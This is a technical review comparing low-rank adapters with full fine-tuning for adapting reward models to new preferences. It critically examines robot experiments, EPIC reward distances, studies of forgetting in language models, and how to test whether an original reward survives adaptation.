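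In the robot experiments, Marta and colleagues list a single learning rate, 0.0003, among the settings shared by all their reward models. If the best rate for an adapter were ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning in such small networks too, 0.0003 couldn't be right for both. If it suited the adapter, it would be far too high for full fine-tuning and could have caused some of the forgetting. Thinking Machines measured this ratio only on language models, so it isn't evidence that the robot result is wrong, but it is a reason to repeat the comparison with the rate tuned separately for each method.

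The rank seems to need less attention. Sidahmed and colleagues found no clear trend between ranks 1 and 16. Accuracy on harmlessness was 76.0% at rank 1, 78.7% at rank 4, 79.1% at rank 8 and 75.0% at rank 16. Thinking Machines used an α of 32 and couldn't improve on it. It also found that large batches can hurt performance more with adapters than with full fine-tuning, which is another reason to use small batches when there are only a few hundred pairs. All of this advice is meant to improve performance on the new data. A developer who also cares about the old reward should test the settings on a set of old comparisons, because the learning rate that best fits the new labels may not be the one that changes the old scores least.

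How many pairs a language reward model needs to learn a new style is still unclear. Based on Wang and colleagues' results, 1,000 to 3,000 is a sensible first guess for a new task such as judging summaries. A preference for shorter answers might take fewer, but we can't tell from the robot experiments, which used 20 to 400 labels with much smaller models.

What the labellers judge matters as much for text as for drawers. If they only mark which answer is shorter, a short wrong answer beats a long correct one, and training lowers the reward for correctness. Developers can instead ask for an overall preference, or have labellers compare two versions of the same answer that differ only in style.

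The pairs should also cover the range of prompts that the policy will face. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026), a paper on personalising a language model's answers without changing its weights, shows that one person's taste can vary with the question. In one dataset, a user preferred numbered steps for a lasagne recipe but flowing prose for advice on last-minute studying. An adapter trained only on this user's recipe choices could learn to reward numbered steps for every prompt.

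## Testing whether the original reward survived, and how full fine-tuning compares

Developers can test an adapted reward model by examining its scores directly or by training a policy on it and measuring what the policy does. Marta and colleagues mostly used the second method, measuring each policy's original return (total reward for the old task) and style return (total reward for the added preference). Both returns come from known reward functions, so errors in the reward models don't distort the measurement.

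### The simulated comparison

The comparison covers six simulated tasks. In three, a robot arm closes a drawer, presses a button, or presses a button with a wall in the way. In the other three, a robot walks or runs on two or four legs. Each task has a smaller and a larger set of new preference pairs, which makes 12 conditions. Each result is the average of five training runs with different random seeds.

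Marta and colleagues compared the adapter with full fine-tuning and two other methods, SURF and co-training. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) designed SURF to need fewer human labels. The reward model predicts which clip is preferred in each of many unlabelled pairs, and a prediction becomes a training label if the model is confident enough. Marta and colleagues list a threshold of 99%, which requires the two clips' scores to differ by at least ln 99, or about 4.6. SURF also crops the labelled clips at random, since a person would probably judge a slightly shorter or shifted clip the same way. On a robot-arm task, Park and colleagues reached nearly 100% success with a few hundred comparisons, while the same system without these additions reached about 50%.

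SURF's extra labels may help prevent forgetting, though it wasn't designed for that. If the reward model still ranks a closed drawer above an open one with high confidence, it will produce labels with the same ranking.

Co-training trains the reward model on both the old and new comparisons. It is mainly a reference point, since the old data may be unavailable.

The table shows the original return followed by the style return for seven of the 12 conditions. Higher is better for both, so a style return of −18 is better than −94.

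| Task and number of new pairs | Adapter | Full fine-tuning | SURF | Co-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer-Close, 200 | 3576 / −94 | 2971 / −18 | 3506 / −126 | 2432 / −29 |
| Drawer-Close, 400 | 4622 / −3.9 | 3412 / −10.7 | 4203 / −1.0 | 3663 / −3.0 |
| Button-Press, 200 | 1044 / −13 | 210 / −22 | 738 / −21 | 1035 / −4.9 |
| Button-Press-Wall, 400 | 1645 / −13.4 | 727 / −4.9 | 1585 / −8.7 | 1392 / −6.1 |
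| Walker, 100 | 686 / 917 | 333 / 864 | 632 / 856 | 622 / 916 |
| Cheetah, 20 | 429 / −92 | 210 / −56 | 226 / −49 | 294 / −116 |
| Quadruped, 100 | 191 / 870 | 118 / 844 | 187 / 873 | 131 / 867 |

The adapter had a higher original return than full fine-tuning in all 12 conditions. Full fine-tuning reached between 20% and 83% of the adapter's original return, with a median of about 61%. The adapter also had a higher style return in eight of the 12 conditions.

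The largest gap was in Button-Press with 200 pairs, where full fine-tuning scored 210 and the adapter scored 1044. Full fine-tuning also had the worse style return there. Marta and colleagues explain that an arm that can't reach the button also has little chance to adapt to the preference.

In Drawer-Close with 200 pairs, full fine-tuning's return on the original task was about 600 lower than the adapter's, but its arm stayed almost entirely on the preferred side. An owner could reasonably prefer either result. A high style return doesn't show that the arm closed the drawer, because an arm that waited on the right without touching the drawer would get a perfect style return.

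This condition also shows that a method can keep more of the old reward by learning less of the new one. The adapter's style return was below that of full fine-tuning in three of the six tasks with the smaller sets of pairs, but only in Button-Press-Wall with the larger sets. It would be fairer to compare the original returns when both methods have reached the same style return, for example by stopping full fine-tuning at several points. In their main results, Marta and colleagues report only one pair of returns per method in each condition.

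### How reliable the differences are

Five runs per condition leave a lot of uncertainty. In Drawer-Close with 200 pairs, the original returns are 3576 ± 927 for the adapter and 2971 ± 854 for full fine-tuning. Marta and colleagues don't define the ± in this table, though the shaded bands in their training curves are standard errors. The gap of 605 is only about half its own standard error if the ± figures are standard errors too, and about equal to it if they are standard deviations, so the gap isn't convincing on its own in either case. The ± ranges for the two methods overlap in six of the 12 conditions.

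The consistency across tasks is better evidence. The two conditions within a task share an original reward model, so it is safer to count them as one result. If the methods were equally good, the adapter would win all six tasks about one time in 64. The evidence on style is weaker, because even if all 12 conditions were independent, an equally good method would win eight or more of them 19% of the time.

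The adapter and SURF look roughly equal. The adapter's original return was higher in eight conditions, equal in one and lower in three, while its style return was higher in five and lower in seven. The ranges for the original return overlap in every condition except Cheetah with 20 pairs. Marta and colleagues report an average increase of 21.24% over SURF but don't explain how they calculated it. For the original return alone, the average increase is about 12%, or between 4% and 5% without that Cheetah condition. They also list a different policy network for SURF in the walking and running tasks, with three layers of 256 units instead of two layers of 1,024.

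Developers can also use both methods at once. When Marta and colleagues combined the adapter with SURF's extra labels and cropping, the original return was higher than with either method alone in all 12 conditions. In Drawer-Close with 200 pairs, for example, the combination earned 3945 on the original task and −81 on style.

This result is also a second test of the adapter against full fine-tuning, assuming ordinary SURF updates all the reward model's weights. Adding the adapter to SURF improved the original return in all 12 conditions and the style return in 11. This is stronger evidence on style than the main comparison.

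Co-training keeps training on the old comparisons, so it should forget least, yet its original return was below the adapter's in 11 of 12 conditions. In Drawer-Close with 200 pairs, it was the lowest of all, at 2432 ± 1012. This may be partly noise, and Marta and colleagues don't describe how they mixed the old and new pairs. But a lack of old comparisons can't explain co-training's low return, so it may not fully explain the low return of full fine-tuning either.

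Training on more new pairs also raised the original return for every method in every task. This suggests that the labels reflected the sum of the old and new rewards, because adding labels based on style alone should have pushed the reward further from the old task.

### The combined return and the missing baseline

Marta and colleagues highlight that the adapter's combined return (original plus style) in Drawer-Close was on average 19.46% higher than that of the other methods. This roughly matches their table, where it is about 20% higher than the mean of the three alternatives with 200 pairs and 23% higher with 400.

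However, the combined return adds an original-task return in the thousands to a style return in the tens. With 200 pairs, the adapter scored 606 higher than the mean of the alternatives on the original task and 36 lower on style. Its combined return was therefore 570, or 20%, higher, even though it did worse than average on the new objective. Eliminating the remaining style penalty would raise the adapter's combined return by less than 3%. The 19.46% figure therefore mainly reflects the original return. A useful combined score would first put the two returns on comparable scales.

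The table also leaves out policies trained on the unadapted reward model, so it compares methods after adaptation but doesn't show how much each one forgot. If a policy trained on the old reward model would earn 4,700 in Drawer-Close, the adapter's 4,622 with 400 pairs would mean that almost nothing was lost. If that policy would earn only 3,000, the new pairs would have improved the robot at its old task. The style return has the same problem, because we don't know what penalty the arm would have received before adaptation.

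The closest test to this baseline is a trial in Cheetah with adapter weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. At a weight of 0, the policy trains on the old reward. Higher weights lowered the original return and raised the style return. Marta and colleagues show these results only as training curves for this one task.

### Two real robots

Marta and colleagues also moved the finished policies from simulation to two real robots without further training. Spot, a four-legged robot, had to follow a person while staying on a preferred side, and an arm with seven joints had to close a drawer slowly. They didn't test co-training on either robot.

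| | Adapter | SURF | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot: reached the goal, of 20 episodes | 13 (65%) | 15 (75%) | 2 (10%) |
| Spot: near-collisions, of 20 episodes | 2 (10%) | 8 (40%) | 4 (20%) |
| Spot: average distance from the goal | 0.59 m | 1.13 m | 0.61 m |
| Arm: average distance pushed, 6 episodes | 2.58 cm | 1.40 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Arm: average speed, 6 episodes | 1.8 cm/s | 2.9 cm/s | 2.3 cm/s |

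Spot succeeded if it came within half a metre of a goal position near the person. A near-collision means its built-in collision avoidance had to intervene. If the adapter and full fine-tuning had produced equally good policies, a gap as large as 13 successes to 2 would occur less than 0.1% of the time. The difference between 13 and 15 successes means little. If the adapter and SURF policies were equally safe, a gap in near-collisions as large as theirs would occur about 6% of the time. The gap in near-collisions between the adapter and full fine-tuning could easily be chance.

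These calculations cover only variation between episodes. Marta and colleagues seem to have tested one trained policy per method, and the simulations show that policies from the same method can vary widely between training runs, so the full fine-tuning policy may have come from an unlucky run.

The distances also make the 10% success rate look less dramatic. If 18 of 20 episodes failed and the average distance was 0.61 metres, the failures must have averaged between 0.62 and 0.68 metres from the goal. The robot typically missed the half-metre circle by less than 20 centimetres. By the same arithmetic, SURF's five failures averaged at least 3 metres from the goal. The room was 3 metres square, so SURF's success rate and average distance are hard to reconcile.

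None of the policies closed the real drawer completely, because its spring behaved differently from the simulated one. The adapter's policy pushed the drawer furthest and moved most slowly, both of which the owner wanted. After full fine-tuning, the arm moved the drawer half a millimetre. The speeds are harder to interpret, because an arm pushing against a stiff spring moves slowly whatever its policy has learned. With six episodes per method and no reported spread, this is a useful demonstration but weak evidence about the size of the effect.

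### Comparing the scores directly

A policy's behavior can be a misleading test of the reward model it was trained on. As Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, a good reward model looks bad if policy training fails. A bad one can also look good. Suppose the owner prefers a drawer closed from the right to one closed from the left, and prefers either to one left open. If the reward model ranks the open drawer above the one closed from the left, its policy will still close the drawer from the right, and the test won't reveal the error. If something later blocks the right side, the robot will leave the drawer open.

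Gleave and colleagues therefore introduced EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions without training a policy. It first removes differences that can't change which policy is best. One such difference is potential shaping, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Φ can be any function of the state, and γ, the discount factor, reduces the value of later rewards. A robot might, for example, get a bonus for moving its hand towards the handle and lose it again for moving away. Over a long episode, these payments cancel out except for a term that depends on the starting state.

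To remove the shaping, EPIC replaces each reward R(s, a, s′), where a is the action, with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Shaping raises or lowers the averages by the same amounts as the reward itself, so it drops out. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a sample of transitions, and the distance is

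D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Because it uses a correlation, multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the distance. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists both among EPIC's invariances, along with shaping.

Marta and colleagues report EPIC distances from the original reward for Drawer-Close only. Under the standard definition, they correspond to these correlations:

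| | Adapter | SURF | Co-training | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC distance | 0.216 | 0.257 | 0.311 | 0.327 |
| Correlation with the original reward | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The reward trained with the adapter stayed closer to the original than the fully fine-tuned one did. Marta and colleagues conclude that the adapter retains more of the original reward while adapting to the new style. But a distance of zero from the original would mean that the model had learned nothing that could change the best policy, so a smaller distance isn't automatically better.

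An adapter can move a reward far from the original without doing harm, as in the made-up drawer example from earlier. The old reward was 3p, where p is the drawer's progress, and a good adapter added 2s for working from the right. If progress is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each side is equally likely, the old and adapted rewards have a correlation of 0.65 and a distance of 0.42. This adapter did exactly what the owner asked, but its distance from the old reward is larger than that of full fine-tuning in the experiment. The adapter that erased the reward for closing the drawer would have a distance of 0.71.

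Marta and colleagues apparently measured the distances after training on 200 pairs. In that condition, the adapter and SURF stayed closest to the original reward and had the worst style returns, −94 and −126. Co-training and full fine-tuning moved further away and had much better style returns, −29 and −18. The adapter could therefore have stayed close because it protected the original reward or because it learned less. Measuring the distance to the sum of the original and style rewards would help to separate these explanations, and is possible in a simulation where both reward functions are known.

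EPIC also comes with a guarantee, but it is too weak to help here. Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy that is best for one reward loses at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

of the return it could have earned on the other. ‖R‖ is the typical size of that other reward, and K (at least 1) accounts for transitions that the policies visit more often than the sample does. However, no two of these policies can differ in return by more than 2K‖R‖ / (1 − γ) anyway, so the guarantee adds information only when D is below 0.125. All four measured distances are higher. A large distance doesn't prove harm either, since Gleave and colleagues show that EPIC gives no lower limit on the loss.

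In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) criticise EPIC for combining states at random. The calculation then includes impossible moves, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, and a learned reward model is unreliable on moves unlike any in its training data. In their simulations, a distance that uses only approximately possible moves better predicted how well policies performed. Random sampling is probably less of a problem for the robot's reward model, which takes only the current state and action as input. A randomly drawn next state can't affect its score, although a randomly drawn action may still be rare in its training data.

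### A test for a language reward model

Testing a language reward model is cheaper, because developers can compare the old and adapted models on preference pairs without training a policy. They need pairs for the old objective, pairs for the new one, and pairs on which the two objectives disagree. If the new objective is brevity, the sets might look like this:

| Held-out pairs | Example | Desired result |
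|---|---|---|
| Old objective | A correct and a wrong answer of equal length | About as accurate as the old model |
| New objective | Two correct answers, one of them shorter | More accurate than the old model |
| Objectives disagree | A long correct answer and a short wrong one | The balance the developers chose beforehand |

None of these pairs should come from either model's training data. If the old model had trained on some of the old-objective pairs, it might have memorised their labels, and the adapted model would then seem to have forgotten more than it had.

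Pairs on which the objectives disagree can reveal a change that the other sets miss. In the made-up drawer example, the good adapter ranks every pair correctly when only progress or only side differs. It still reverses some of the old model's choices, but this can show up only in pairs where progress favors one member and side favors the other.

Developers can compare an adapter with full fine-tuning by tuning the learning rate separately for each method, picking versions that are equally accurate on the new pairs, and measuring each version's accuracy on the old pairs. Without matching accuracy on the new pairs, a method could look better at preserving the original reward only because it learned less of the new objective.

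Suppose the old model correctly ranks 400 of a developer's 500 old pairs. The adapted model misranks 40 of those 400 but correctly ranks 25 of the 100 that the old model got wrong. It ranks 385 pairs correctly, so accuracy falls from 80% to 77%.

The 435 pairs that didn't change carry no information about the direction of the change. If the adaptation had done no net harm, each of the other 65 would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

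z = (40 − 25) / √(40 + 25) ≈ 1.9.

If there were no real change, a result at least this far from zero would occur about 6% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% threshold. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 0.1 percentage points to a loss of about 6.1. The developer can't yet conclude that the model has forgotten anything, but if they can accept a loss of at most 2 points, they also can't conclude that the original reward has been adequately preserved.

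With 1,000 pairs and the same proportions, z would be 2.6, which is fairly strong evidence of a loss. An 80% chance of detecting a loss of this kind requires about 1,100 pairs. Using the same pairs for both models also matters, because two separate samples of 500 with results of 80% and 77% would give a z of only 1.2.

If most of the 40 new errors are in one area, such as medical questions, the model may have become much worse in that area even though its overall accuracy barely changed. Developers should also compare the average gaps between the scores of good and bad answers, because these gaps can shrink even when the model still ranks every pair correctly.

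If developers have no labelled old pairs, they can check how often the adapted model agrees with the old one. In the example, the two models would agree on 435 of 500 pairs, or 87%. But the 65 disagreements include 25 corrections, so agreement measures how much the model has changed rather than how much worse it has become.

### Why one set of old pairs may not be enough

The old pairs should come from several sources. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested language reward models on their training dataset and on other datasets meant to capture the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. A small language model labelled the training pairs for a larger one, and all the models had rank-16 adapters.

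An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset in several ways. The "naive" method uses the small model's labels directly, while the "confidence-based" method also encourages the larger model to make confident predictions of its own. The last row shows a model trained on the dataset's original labels.

| Training on HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
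|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Confidence-based | 71.9% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| Original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

A developer who looked only at HelpSteer3 would choose the naive method, which was almost 4 points more accurate there. But on Anthropic Helpful, the naive method was more than 6 points less accurate and not far above chance. Even with the original labels, which were better, the model reached only 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, compared with 72.6% for a model trained on that dataset's own labels.

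The datasets differ in several ways at once, so Le and colleagues can't attribute these gaps to a single cause. HelpSteer3 prompts average 565 tokens and Anthropic Helpful prompts average 162, and the people or models that labelled the pairs followed different procedures. The experiment also doesn't measure forgetting, because the language models had no earlier reward to lose, but it does show that a low-rank adapter can score well on data like its training set and much worse on other data. Halving the rank to 8 raised the naive Llama model's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful by only 1.4 points and lowered a Qwen model's accuracy on all three datasets.

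Accuracy on the training dataset can rise without falling on the others. Le and colleagues also tried penalising changes to the model's internal representations during training. The resulting Llama model was more accurate than the naive one on all three datasets, with 77.6% on HelpSteer3 and 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful. A developer who measured accuracy only on the training dataset could not have known whether accuracy on the other two had risen or fallen.

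Small differences in pairwise accuracy can matter when a reward model has to choose among several answers. Le and colleagues had the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 pick the best of four answers from UltraFeedback. The model with the penalty was 2.6 points more accurate than the naive one on pairs and 3.7 points more accurate at picking the best answer (48.9% versus 45.2%). It may therefore be worth collecting enough comparisons to confirm a 3-point loss on old pairs.

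## Whether the low rank is what protects the original reward

The adapters in the drawer's reward model have more than enough trainable weights to memorise 200 new labels. Even at rank 2, they would have about ten weights per label. The small number of weights therefore can't by itself explain why policies from the adapters kept more of the original return than those from full fine-tuning.

The rank limit might explain it, but the two methods differed in other ways too. Marta and colleagues apparently left the output layer frozen under the adapter, while full fine-tuning trains every layer. The adapter may have learned less of the new style. And they used one learning rate for both methods, although the same rate can move the two kinds of model by very different amounts. Each explanation makes its own prediction:

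| Why an adapter might keep more of the old scoring | What should then happen |
|---|---|
| It can change each layer in only a few directions | At equal accuracy on the new objective, the adapter still forgets less, and a higher rank forgets more |
| It learns less of the new objective | The advantage disappears at equal accuracy |
| Its output layer is frozen | Full fine-tuning with a frozen output layer forgets as little as the adapter |
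| Its learning rate or stopping time keeps it closer to the original model | Full fine-tuning at a lower rate, or for fewer steps, forgets as little as the adapter |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and they are hard to separate because an ordinary adapter changes all the relevant factors together. For example, *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares an adapter with full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on a language model. The adapter moved the weights about one-seventh as far and left the input and output layers unchanged.

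Nearly all the evidence comes from language models, and most of it concerns the loss of general abilities rather than of a reward.

### Less learning

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared low-rank adapters with full fine-tuning by training the language model Llama-2-7B on either code or mathematics. Their adapters had ranks of 16, 64 and 256 and covered the attention and feed-forward layers. They searched for the best learning rate for each method. They measured forgetting by the model's average accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science.

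After 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems, and the model with a rank-256 adapter solved 22.4%. The adapter model scored higher on the older abilities, at 61.7% against 54.5%. Adapters of higher rank generally learned more and forgot more. We would expect these results if adapters forget less only because they learn less.

Biderman and colleagues therefore also compared forgetting at similar levels of learning. When they trained on about 100,000 coding questions with answers, the rank-256 adapter peaked at 49.8% on the programming problems and full fine-tuning at 49.7%, and the adapter forgot less. The adapter reached its peak after four passes through the data and full fine-tuning after eight, so the shorter training may account for some of the difference in forgetting. For mathematical questions, full fine-tuning offered the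 better trade-off between learning and forgetting. They found it difficult to conclude that the two methods differ fundamentally in this trade-off.

Learning less was clearly an important reason that adapters forgot less in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), which trained BERT, a small language model, on several classification tasks in turn. Over five runs, accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with adapters. Yet full fine-tuning finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so it must have learned far more in the first place.

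But adapters sometimes forget less even when they learn as much. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues trained another small language model, RoBERTa-base, on six classification tasks and got equivalent accuracy from both methods. On every task, the model lost more of its ability to predict its original training text under full fine-tuning. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result for models that reason step by step. At all three model sizes tested, adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, but with little loss on mathematics, science and coding tests.

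The advantage isn't reliable, though. In one comparison in *Least but not Last* (2026), the adapter and full fine-tuning were almost equally accurate on the new task (92.95% and 92.93%), but the adapter forgot more, with a forgetting score of 6.62 against 5.30. On another task, the adapter was more accurate and forgot less.

Thinking Machines found that adapters match full fine-tuning when they cover all the layers and have enough capacity for the information in the training data. An adapter has enough capacity for a few hundred preferences, so if the drawer's adapter learned less of the preferred style, the learning rate or the number of updates is a more likely cause than the adapter's size. Thinking Machines compared how well the two methods learn but did not measure forgetting.

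### Learning rate and distance

The choice of learning rate can reverse the result. Shuttleworth and colleagues found settings of the learning rate and α at which an adapter forgot more than full fine-tuning, with almost the same accuracy on the new task. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) varied the learning rate for both methods and always found a full fine-tuning run that learned more and forgot less than the adapter. When it kept only the rate at which each method learned best, it reproduced the pattern Biderman and colleagues had seen.

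Tuning each method for accuracy on the new task is therefore not enough for a fair test of forgetting. The full fine-tuning run with the best score on the new task may have moved much further from the original model than it needed to, and a run with a slightly lower score might have kept far more of the old ability.

The distance that matters seems to be the change in the model's predictions rather than in its weights. *RL's Razor* examined this in a three-layer network that had learned to sort images of digits and clothing. Further training used only the digits, and forgetting was the loss of accuracy on clothing. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence, averaged over the digit images:

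KL = Σ P₀(y) log[P₀(y) / P(y)],

where P₀(y) and P(y) are the probabilities that the original and the retrained model give to answer y. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71% in language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for between 34% and 58%. The rank of the update couldn't explain any of the variation, because all the training methods produced full-rank updates. None of them was a low-rank adapter, since the paper compares reinforcement learning with training on example answers.

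The same formula works for a reward model, which gives a probability for each preference pair. If training raises that probability from 50% to 88%, the divergence is 0.43. But a small divergence on the new pairs does not guarantee that the model has kept the old reward. In the made-up drawer example, only one of the two adapters kept the reward for closing, but both have the same divergence from the original if the drawer ends up closed in both clips of every new pair. Developers need old pairs to tell the two adapters apart.

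### Few directions of change

It is not obvious that a low rank should shield the old scores at all. Take one layer, a state i from the new preferences and a state j from the old task. Let x be the layer's input for each state, and let u contain the slopes of the score with respect to the layer's outputs. A small step of gradient descent that raises the score of i changes the score of j in proportion to

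- full fine-tuning: (uᵢ·uⱼ)(xᵢ·xⱼ)
- adapter, at its first step: (uᵢ·uⱼ)(Axᵢ·Axⱼ)

At the start, A is random, so Axᵢ·Axⱼ is on average proportional to xᵢ·xⱼ. The adapter's step therefore affects the old state, relative to the new one, about as much as full fine-tuning does. The randomness also adds an error, which at rank 16 is typically a quarter of the product of the two inputs' lengths. If the inputs are orthogonal (xᵢ·xⱼ = 0), full fine-tuning of that layer doesn't change state j's score, while the adapter shifts it slightly up or down.

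The calculation holds only for the first step, after which A and B both change. But it fits Thinking Machines' argument that adapters on all layers at first learn in much the same way as full fine-tuning. The low rank gives no general reason to expect less forgetting early in training.

Later in training, a low rank can even cause forgetting. Any weight matrix can be split into directions with different strengths, called singular vectors and singular values. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that full fine-tuning mostly adjusted the directions already in a matrix, while adapters added strong new directions unlike any already there, which they call intruder dimensions. Weakening these dimensions after training restored much of the model's ability to predict its original training text and barely reduced accuracy on the new task, which is good evidence that they were a cause of the forgetting.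 In a model trained on mathematics, the intruder dimensions disappeared at a rank of 2,048.

Low-rank adapters also differ in how much forgetting they cause. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that an ordinary adapter substantially reduced a model's performance on its earlier domain, and that penalising the adapter's changes recovered about four percentage points. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), the standard adapter caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. PiSSA, a variant that starts from the strongest directions of the frozen matrix, often caused more, even at the same learning rate. The number of directions an adapter uses evidently doesn't fully determine how much the model forgets, and which directions it uses may matter more.

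### The frozen output layer

Han, Song and Park (2026) provide the strongest evidence for the output layer in *A Deafening Silence*. They continued training language models on 40 million tokens of Korean text and measured how much the models' loss on English and code increased, in nats. An increase of one nat means that the model gives the correct next token a probability about 2.7 times lower, on a geometric average.

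They put rank-16 adapters on Qwen2.5-0.5B and compared keeping the output layer frozen, as is usual with adapters, with letting it train at the same learning rate. They repeated the comparison on TinyLlama, a model about twice the size, and added runs without an adapter. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Model and training | Forgetting (nats) | Learning of Korean (nats) |
|---|---|---|
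| Qwen: adapter, output frozen | 0.121 | 0.233 |
| Qwen: adapter, output trained | 2.820 | 0.194 |
| TinyLlama: adapter, output frozen | 0.062 | 0.321 |
| TinyLlama: adapter, output trained | 1.018 | 0.319 |
| TinyLlama: all weights, own learning rate | 0.355 | 0.446 |
| TinyLlama: all but output, same rate | 0.188 | 0.438 |
| TinyLlama: all but output, ten times that rate | 5.129 | −0.137 |

Han and colleagues found that training the output layer increased forgetting 23-fold on Qwen. Qwen uses a single table of weights for both its input and its output, so training the output layer also split that table in two. TinyLlama has separate tables, and its forgetting still rose 16-fold while the amount learned hardly changed, so differences in learning can't explain that increase. But they appear to have trained all of the output layer's weights, so their comparison doesn't show what a low-rank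 adapter on that layer would have done.

A frozen output layer isn't the whole explanation either. Without an adapter, freezing it removed 47% of TinyLlama's forgetting at the usual learning rate for full fine-tuning. At the adapter's learning rate, ten times higher, the same model forgot 5.13 nats and also became worse at Korean, while the adapter model forgot only 0.062 nats. Han and colleagues conclude that the rank limit protects the model only at the high learning rates that adapters use.

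In their full fine-tuning runs on Qwen, lowering the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00003 cut forgetting by 78%, from 0.629 to 0.137 nats, while learning fell by only 15%, from 0.376 to 0.319. The adapter forgot slightly less than full fine-tuning at the lower rate, at 0.121 nats, but it also learned much less. The low rank seems to limit the damage from a high learning rate more than it specially protects old abilities.

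The damage in the output layer has a specific mechanism. The layer has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. For token t, the slope of the loss is

(pₜ − 1)h if t is the correct next token, and pₜh if it isn't,

where pₜ is the token's predicted probability and h is the model's internal representation. A token that never occurs in the Korean text therefore only ever gets pushed down. Each push is tiny because pₜ is tiny, but Adam, the optimiser, rescales it:

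step = learning rate × average slope / (typical size of the slope + ε).

When the pushes all point the same way, the average slope is about as large as the typical one, so the ratio is close to 1 and the row moves at almost the full learning rate, however small the pushes are. The rows for tokens needed in English or code drift steadily away from their old values. Normally ε is too small to stop this. When Han and colleagues raised it for the released output layer alone, Qwen's forgetting fell from 2.820 to 0.252 nats.

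We shouldn't expect a 23-fold effect from freezing a reward head, because the head has only one row, which every preference pair trains, and no rows for absent tokens. For a single pair, the gradient is proportional to the difference between the two items' internal representations, so a feature that is the same in both contributes nothing to it.

A weaker version of the problem could still occur. Suppose arms working from the right also hold the gripper slightly higher. The difference is small but consistent, so Adam could change the head's weight for gripper height almost as fast as its weight for the side. Freezing the head would prevent this in the last layer, but the hidden layers could still change the features that the head turns into a score. This is an inference from how the training works, since Han and colleagues tested no reward models.

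Freezing the head may also explain part of the adapter's advantage in the robot experiments. Marta and colleagues could check this by rerunning full fine-tuning with the head frozen.

### A controlled comparison on a scoring task

The closest scoring task with a careful comparison is detecting unsafe prompts. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter language model to label prompts as safe or unsafe. In their main test, a new head produced two numbers, and the logistic function of their difference gave the probability that the prompt was unsafe. The Bradley–Terry formula applies the same function to the difference between two items' scores. Both methods in the comparison trained the head in full, so a frozen output layer can't explain any difference between their results.

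They used 29,095 prompts and 15 runs per method. The accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Learning rates | Adapter | Full fine-tuning | Lead of full fine-tuning (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset | 82.6% (2.0) | 84.6% (0.4) | 2.06 points (1.17 to 2.95) |
| Tuned | 84.4% (0.7) | 84.1% (0.6) | −0.37 points (−0.75 to 0.00) |

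The preset learning rates followed the usual rule that an adapter needs ten times the rate of full fine-tuning. Alderete and colleagues then tried six rates for each method on separate validation data. The best rate was a quarter of the preset one for both, so the tenfold ratio was right, but both rates were too high. On the validation data, the adapter scored 3.4 points lower at its preset rate than at its best rate, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points lower. At five times the preset rates, the adapter fell to 68.0%, while full fine-tuning still reached 83.2%.

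The criterion for equivalence, set before the runs, was that the whole 90% interval for the difference between the methods lie within two points of zero. With tuned learning rates, the methods met it easily. With the preset rates, full fine-tuning would have seemed to learn this task better, but the difference came from the learning rate.

The comparison also depended on what the model had to produce. In a second model of the same size, which generates text, the adapter trailed by 2.65 points when it learned to write only a verdict. The gap disappeared when it also learned to write a one-sentence reason after the verdict, although neither rate was tuned for this model.

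Smaller studies can miss real differences between methods because results vary across runs. If the standard deviation across runs is two points, five runs per method give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3.5 points, and 15 runs per method give the same chance of detecting a difference of about 2 points. Tuning the learning rate reduced the adapter's standard deviation by two-thirds.

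However, the experiment does not directly measure forgetting, because before training the model was no better than chance at spotting unsafe prompts and had no earlier scoring to lose. At the preset rates, the adapter did worse on unfamiliar prompts, wrongly flagging 37.9% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious, compared with 27.1% for full fine-tuning. The preset rate was a poor choice for the adapter, so this gap may have little to do with the low rank.

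### The missing experiment

None of these studies adapts the same working reward model with both methods and compares how well the two versions preserve the old scoring once they have learned the new objective equally well. The drawer's reward model would be a good first test because it is small enough to retrain hundreds of times, and a program can label as many pairs for the old and new objectives as needed.

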